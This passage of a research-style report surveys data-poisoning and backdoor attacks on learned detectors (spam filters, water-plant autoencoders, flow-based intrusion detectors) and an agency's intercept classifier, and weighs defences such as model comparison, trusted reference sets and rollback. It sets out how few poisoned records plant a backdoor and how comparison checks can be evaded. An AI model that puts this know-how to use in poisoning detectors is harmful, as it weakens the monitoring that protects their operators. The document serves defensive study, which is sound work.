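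### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried recalculating SpamBayes's two thresholds at each retraining instead of keeping them at 0.15 and 0.9. They trained a filter on half of the training set, scored the other half, and calculated for each possible threshold t

g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + ham above t)

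They put the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90.

Under the dictionary attacks, the filter no longer labeled any ham as spam, and it labeled only a moderate amount unsure. But it labeled almost all spam unsure, even when the attacker had written just 1 percent of the messages, so the user would have had to sort nearly all the spam by hand. New thresholds can undo a shift that moves every score equally, but they cannot separate ham and spam whose scores overlap. ANTIDOTE changed the learning method as well as the threshold.

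Many triage classifiers rank items instead of sorting them by a fixed threshold. If analysts always read the 500 highest-ranked messages, an attack that raises all scores equally does not change which messages they read, and an availability attack cannot increase their workload. An availability attack can still put false leads among the 500, and changing a threshold would not remove them.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

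The attacks on DeepQuarantine, Kaspersky's model for holding back suspicious email, barely changed its precision and recall. The researchers considered several other checks before release. A fixed set of labeled test emails becomes outdated as mail changes. Running the new model for a small group of customers first, known as a dark launch, exposes only attacks that are already active. They preferred to compare the new model with the last stable version.

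Standard statistical tests were little help. On large samples, they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. On small samples, they often found no difference, because the sample might not include any mail from the company under attack.

The researchers then turned to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores must move to match another. For two lists of n scores, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

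W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th scores in the two lists. Suppose the old and new models score the same 10,000 legitimate emails, and the new one raises the scores of 50 emails from a rival company from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, W is 50 × 0.8 / 10,000, or 0.004.

Whether 0.004 is suspicious depends on how much clean models differ from one another. The researchers estimated this by repeatedly sampling the scores of models trained on clean data from different periods. They then flagged a new model if it was further from the old one than those differences would explain. According to Securelist, the test detected most of the attacks and flagged no normal models. It missed the backdoor triggered by a date a year ahead, because none of the test emails carried that date.

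The test has two further gaps. It compares whole sets of scores, so if 50 emails fell from 0.9 to 0.1 while 50 others rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance would be zero. Comparing the two models' scores email by email would reveal these changes. A gradual attack like the Boiling Frog could also keep each new model close to the previous one, so the defender should compare each new model with much older versions too.

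For intercepts, the test is better suited to detecting availability attacks, which change the scores of many harmless items. If a poisoned model lowered the scores of 500 smuggling messages from 0.9 to 0.1 in a collection of 50 million, the distance would be only 0.000008. An agency would therefore have to test relevant messages separately. Even then, the new model might do well on every old message that contains the greeting but miss the first smuggling message that omits it.

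Kaspersky's researchers hid parts of an email's headers one at a time and measured how the model's confidence changed, which showed that a poisoned model relied mostly on the timestamp. An agency could similarly delete the greeting and other recurring phrases from known shipping instructions and check whether their scores fall sharply. This would expose reliance on a phrase that the smugglers already use and may later drop, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose marker appears in none of the test messages.

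### Archives, confirmed cases and rollback

Many of these defenses would work better if the agency had even a small trusted reference set, but a set that only seems trustworthy can be worse than none. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, review earlier tests on images in which five defenses failed once less than 1 percent of their supposedly clean examples were poisoned. A single poisoned image in 100 made one of them perform worse than random selection. Forty-eight professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images that the attacker had subtly altered but left correctly labeled.

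One substitute is an archive of messages from before a group had any reason to mislead the agency. These messages are less likely to be poisoned, and the agency can use them for testing even if they are too old for training. But the agency has to know when the group became suspicious, and a patient opponent may have started poisoning earlier. Old messages also resemble current ones less over time, so a new model's errors on them may come from drift instead of poisoning.

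Independently confirmed cases are better evidence. If customs officers seize a shipment, the messages that arranged it were genuine. But such cases are few. A model that misses 10 percent of relevant messages still has a 12 percent chance of catching all of 20 confirmed messages, and it takes 29 messages to bring that chance below 5 percent. Messages about the same shipment are also alike, so 29 of them provide less evidence than 29 from separate cases. And the confirmed cases come from the smugglers the agency caught, who may write differently from the rest.

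Confirmation can also expose poison, for example when officers find that the shipment described in several messages never existed. Han and colleagues' method compares each training item with a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, and gives the most similar examples the most weight. Against three attacks without backdoors on a standard image collection, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 percent of the data. An agency would face a limitation that Koh and colleagues raise about learning from known outliers, which is that an opponent's next poison may not resemble the last.

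If poisoning is discovered only after release, the agency can roll back to an earlier model. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard does this when false alarms rise, but an integrity attack may not raise them. The agency may learn of the attack months later, from an arrest or a shipment it missed, and then has to work out which version was the last clean one. The older model also won't have been trained on any legitimate changes in traffic since then.

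After restoring the model, the agency also has to remove the items that poisoned it, or retraining on the same data would bring the poison back. That requires a record of when each item entered the training set, where it came from and who labeled it. The signed records that the NSA and its partners recommend would help. The agency would still lose 300 of its 400 relevant examples if it removed everything from the smugglers' phones.

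An agency that suspects poisoning but doesn't know when it began could run the old and new models side by side and send analysts whatever either one flags. An integrity attack would then have to make both models miss the same traffic. However, analysts would also get more false leads, which would make an availability attack easier.

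## Whether neural detectors are harder to poison

The classic attacks on word counts, averages and principal components are more than ten years old. Many detectors are now neural networks, which fit thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights to their training data. Researchers who tried to shift a neural detector's baseline step by step mostly failed at first but mostly succeeded a year later. Others found that a tiny share of altered records could plant a backdoor that only a chosen marker triggers.

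### How an autoencoder detects an attack

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies autoencoders that monitor industrial plants. An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. Training on normal data adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt version as close to the original as possible. The short list cannot hold everything, so the network relies on regularities, such as a tank's level rising while water flows in. It rebuilds readings less accurately when they break these regularities.

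At each moment, the detector takes the largest error on any sensor:

e = max |x̂ⱼ − xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the reading from sensor j and x̂ⱼ is the network's reconstruction. The detector raises an alarm if e stays above a threshold τ throughout a short window. Suppose readings run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.2. If an attacker makes the sensor on a full tank read 0.3 and the network reconstructs 0.8, the error is 0.5, well above the threshold.

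The attacker in the study controls one sensor and wants the detector to accept a false reading that keeps the plant filling the tank until it overflows. The operators regularly retrain the detector on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker knows the weights, the threshold and the retraining schedule. Poisoning succeeds only if the detector raises no alarm on the planned attack, the poison or normal data.

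Kravchik and Shabtai tried two poisoning methods. Interpolation starts from a signal the detector accepts and moves it halfway toward the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on the new signal and the attacker continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimization, runs the training steps in reverse to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the network's error on the planned attack. The attacker then changes the poison to reduce that error.

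### From failure to success

The researchers used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Neither poisoning method could hide any of ten recorded attacks at full strength. When the researchers weakened the attacks, four escaped detection, but one of these needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Both methods failed to hide that attack when the researchers lowered the threshold, τ, from 0.2 to 0.1. Poisoning also failed on the other three once the network monitored two more related signals. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that poisoning is difficult because physical laws tie a plant's signals together, and because a small network has too few weights to change one response without disturbing others.

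*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) largely reversed this result. Interpolation hid all seven attacks tested when the network processed two time steps at once, and six of the seven when it processed 10, 20 or 30. Interpolation needed between 1 and 39 poison samples, each a long stretch of altered signal. For two of the attacks, the network monitored the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020, but the poisoning still worked.

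In the later study, the researchers simulated the attacks by altering clean recordings, because they could not know the true readings during the original attacks. They also changed the network's output layer and its training. The results do not show which of these changes mattered, but they leave little reason to think that autoencoders are inherently robust.

Poisoning them still took a lot of data. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as original training data, which puts the attacker's share ν well above one half. Lowering the threshold or examining longer sequences usually forced the attacker to use more, as did running two detectors side by side. To hide one attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poison samples against a detector that examined two time steps and five against one that examined 22, but 62 against both together.

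A working plant also reacts to false readings, and recordings cannot capture that reaction. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested attacks on a running simulation of a chemical plant. The attacker had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond to the poison and another to predict when the plant would shut down. All four attacks succeeded with 4 to 11 poison samples each, although in one case the detector still raised an alarm just before the shutdown.

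In a separate test on artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network, a different kind of neural network, in all 70 set-ups. But it reduced that network's error by a similar amount, so some attacks might have gone undetected if the starting error had been lower or the threshold higher.

### Attack readings stored as normal

The attackers in these studies had to keep every poison sample below the alarm threshold. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, dropped this requirement and put recorded attacks directly into the data that 11 detectors learned as normal. This could happen in practice if staff mislabeled an archive or an intruder altered it. They also used SWaT and measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

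Adding attack readings equal to 1 percent of the clean data cut the F1 score of an LSTM autoencoder, which processes readings in sequence, from 0.88 to 0.44. A plain autoencoder declined more gradually, from 0.87 to 0.57 when the added readings reached 10 percent. Three non-neural detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbors did worse than the LSTM autoencoder. Four simpler detectors, including one based on PCA, never lost more than 0.07 in F1.

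This ranking does not mean that PCA resists poisoning in general, because Ozbek and colleagues added ordinary attack recordings, whereas the chaff that defeated PCA on the Abilene network was designed to create variance along one route. The added readings could also come from the same attacks as the test readings, sometimes only seconds apart, which probably hurt the nearest-neighbor detectors most. The study is good evidence that a neural detector can learn to accept an attack that was labeled normal in its training data, but weaker evidence about attacks absent from that data.

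### Backdoors in flow records

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses a neural network with five hidden layers. The network learned to sort flow records into harmless traffic and several kinds of attack. Each flow record summarizes one exchange between two computers, with figures such as its duration, the packets per second and the gaps between packets. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 such features.

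The researchers altered a few training records so that an unusual value of one feature would act as a marker, making the network classify an attack as harmless. When they altered 0.001 percent of the records, 28 percent of password-guessing attacks with the marker got through. At 0.002 percent, 79 percent got through, and at 0.005 percent, all of them did. In a training set of 10 million records, those shares would be 100, 200 and 500 records. Timing features made the most effective markers when few records were altered. In a test that altered two features together, accuracy on unmarked traffic stayed at about 97 percent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

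Spelter and colleagues then removed the neurons that responded most to the marker and trained the network further on clean data. This cut the marker's success rate to between 1 and 3 percent in four of five cases. In the fifth, where the attacker had altered 0.005 percent of the records, the marker still worked 26 percent of the time. The tests covered one dataset and one type of network.

### Backdoors in text filters

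Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, planted backdoors in neural spam filters by adding a short quotation to the end of a tenth of the spam in a training set and relabeling those messages as ham. The poisoned filters accepted at least 99 percent of spam that ended with the quotation, while a clean filter accepted 12 or 25 percent, depending on the quotation. Both the poisoned and clean filters classified about 97 percent or more of ordinary mail correctly.

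The text-message study by Li and colleagues tested both broad poisoning and a backdoor on the same kind of neural network. For the broad attack, the researchers reported harmless posts as spam. The detector wrongly blocked between 6 and 8 percent of harmless messages until the false reports made up about half of the spam examples, when the rate rose to 26 percent. The backdoor needed far fewer reports and was effective when they made up 1 percent of the spam examples. Its marker, a brand name such as "google", worked whether the researchers inserted it into harmless posts or into real spam, so checking the labels would not have stopped the attack.

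### Why a rare marker needs so little data

An attacker can shift the centroid detector's baseline by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii because honest data counteracts the shift. Honest data has no such effect on a marker that never occurs in it, because the model learns what the marker means only from the attacker's items.

A simple classifier that adds up evidence makes the difference clear. Suppose relevant messages normally score s, where a positive score means relevant. The attacker gets k similar messages into training with a marker added and the label "harmless". Another m honest relevant messages happen to contain the marker too. Training chooses how much the marker should subtract from the score, w, and pays a charge of λw² for it. With the usual logistic penalty, and the other weights held fixed, the marker cancels all the other evidence when

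k = m + 4λs

The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. With s = 5 (about 99 percent confidence) and λ = 1, the attacker needs 20 poisoned messages if no honest message contains the marker, whether the set holds ten thousand messages or ten million. If 300 honest relevant messages contain it, the attacker needs 320.

The formula is only a rough guide to neural networks, which have no separate weight for each marker. Some training methods also increase λ with the size of the dataset, and k would then grow too. But the formula explains how a detector can resist broad poisoning and still be easy to backdoor.

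### What the attackers controlled

Most of these experiments gave the attacker powers that someone who only sends traffic would lack.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | What an outside sender would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Kravchik and Shabtai, and the two later studies | One sensor's readings, usually with full knowledge of the network | Knowledge of the network |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Which attack readings entered the normal data | Access to the stored data |
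| Spelter and colleagues | Stored training records | Access to the stored records |
| Roychoudhury and Veldanda | Messages, labels and the training itself | Control of labels and training |
| Li and colleagues | Spam reports on social media | Nothing, if the detector trains on public reports |

An outsider can choose a flow's timing by delaying packets, so the marker is realistic. It is harder to get an attack with that marker into the training data labelled as harmless. The 0.001 percent figure applies to an attacker who can edit the training records, so an outsider might have to send far more poison.

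### Backdoors in an intelligence classifier

In the earlier example, the arms smugglers' 500 messages were also 0.001 percent of the agency's collection. That share is too small to move a population-wide baseline much, but it does not rule out a backdoor, which depends on how many marked messages reach the training set and how they are labeled.

Suppose the smugglers want a phrase that makes their instructions look harmless, and the agency draws 40,000 harmless examples at random from 50 million messages without reading them. To get 20 messages containing the phrase into that sample, the smugglers would have to send about 25,000. Each would have to resemble a real instruction, so the current classifier would flag most of them and analysts would notice the increase. If the agency instead trains on messages that analysts have read and dismissed, 20 messages about legal cargo that contain the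 phrase and are written like real instructions might be enough.

Making the classifier flag a rival would be easier. If the smugglers mention a rival firm in their genuine instructions, those messages enter training correctly labeled, like the real spam to which Li and colleagues added brand names. None of these studies tested either kind of backdoor on a classifier for intercepts.

Physical laws might protect a water plant's detector, because an attacker with one false sensor has to match the signals from all the others. They would protect an agency less, because a group that controls its own phones can change its call times, contacts and wording together. Keeping the detector secret also helps less against backdoors than against gradual poisoning. The gradual attacks on autoencoders in 2020 and 2021 used the network's weights and threshold, but the attacker in Li and colleagues' backdoor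 study knew nothing about the detector.

An agency could look for backdoors with the method that Spelter and colleagues propose. For each feature, they searched for the smallest change that made the network classify most attacks as harmless. They did the same with a second network trained on a small set of trusted data, and compared the results. The comparison was necessary because even clean networks are very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned network, 20 other features needed a smaller change than the feature the attacker had used. After the comparison, the attacker's feature ranked first or second in the cases they report.

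An agency without a trusted reference set would have no reliable second network. The search is also practical only because flow records have a fixed list of features. A marker in intercepted text could be any phrase, and analysts can test only the phrases they think of.
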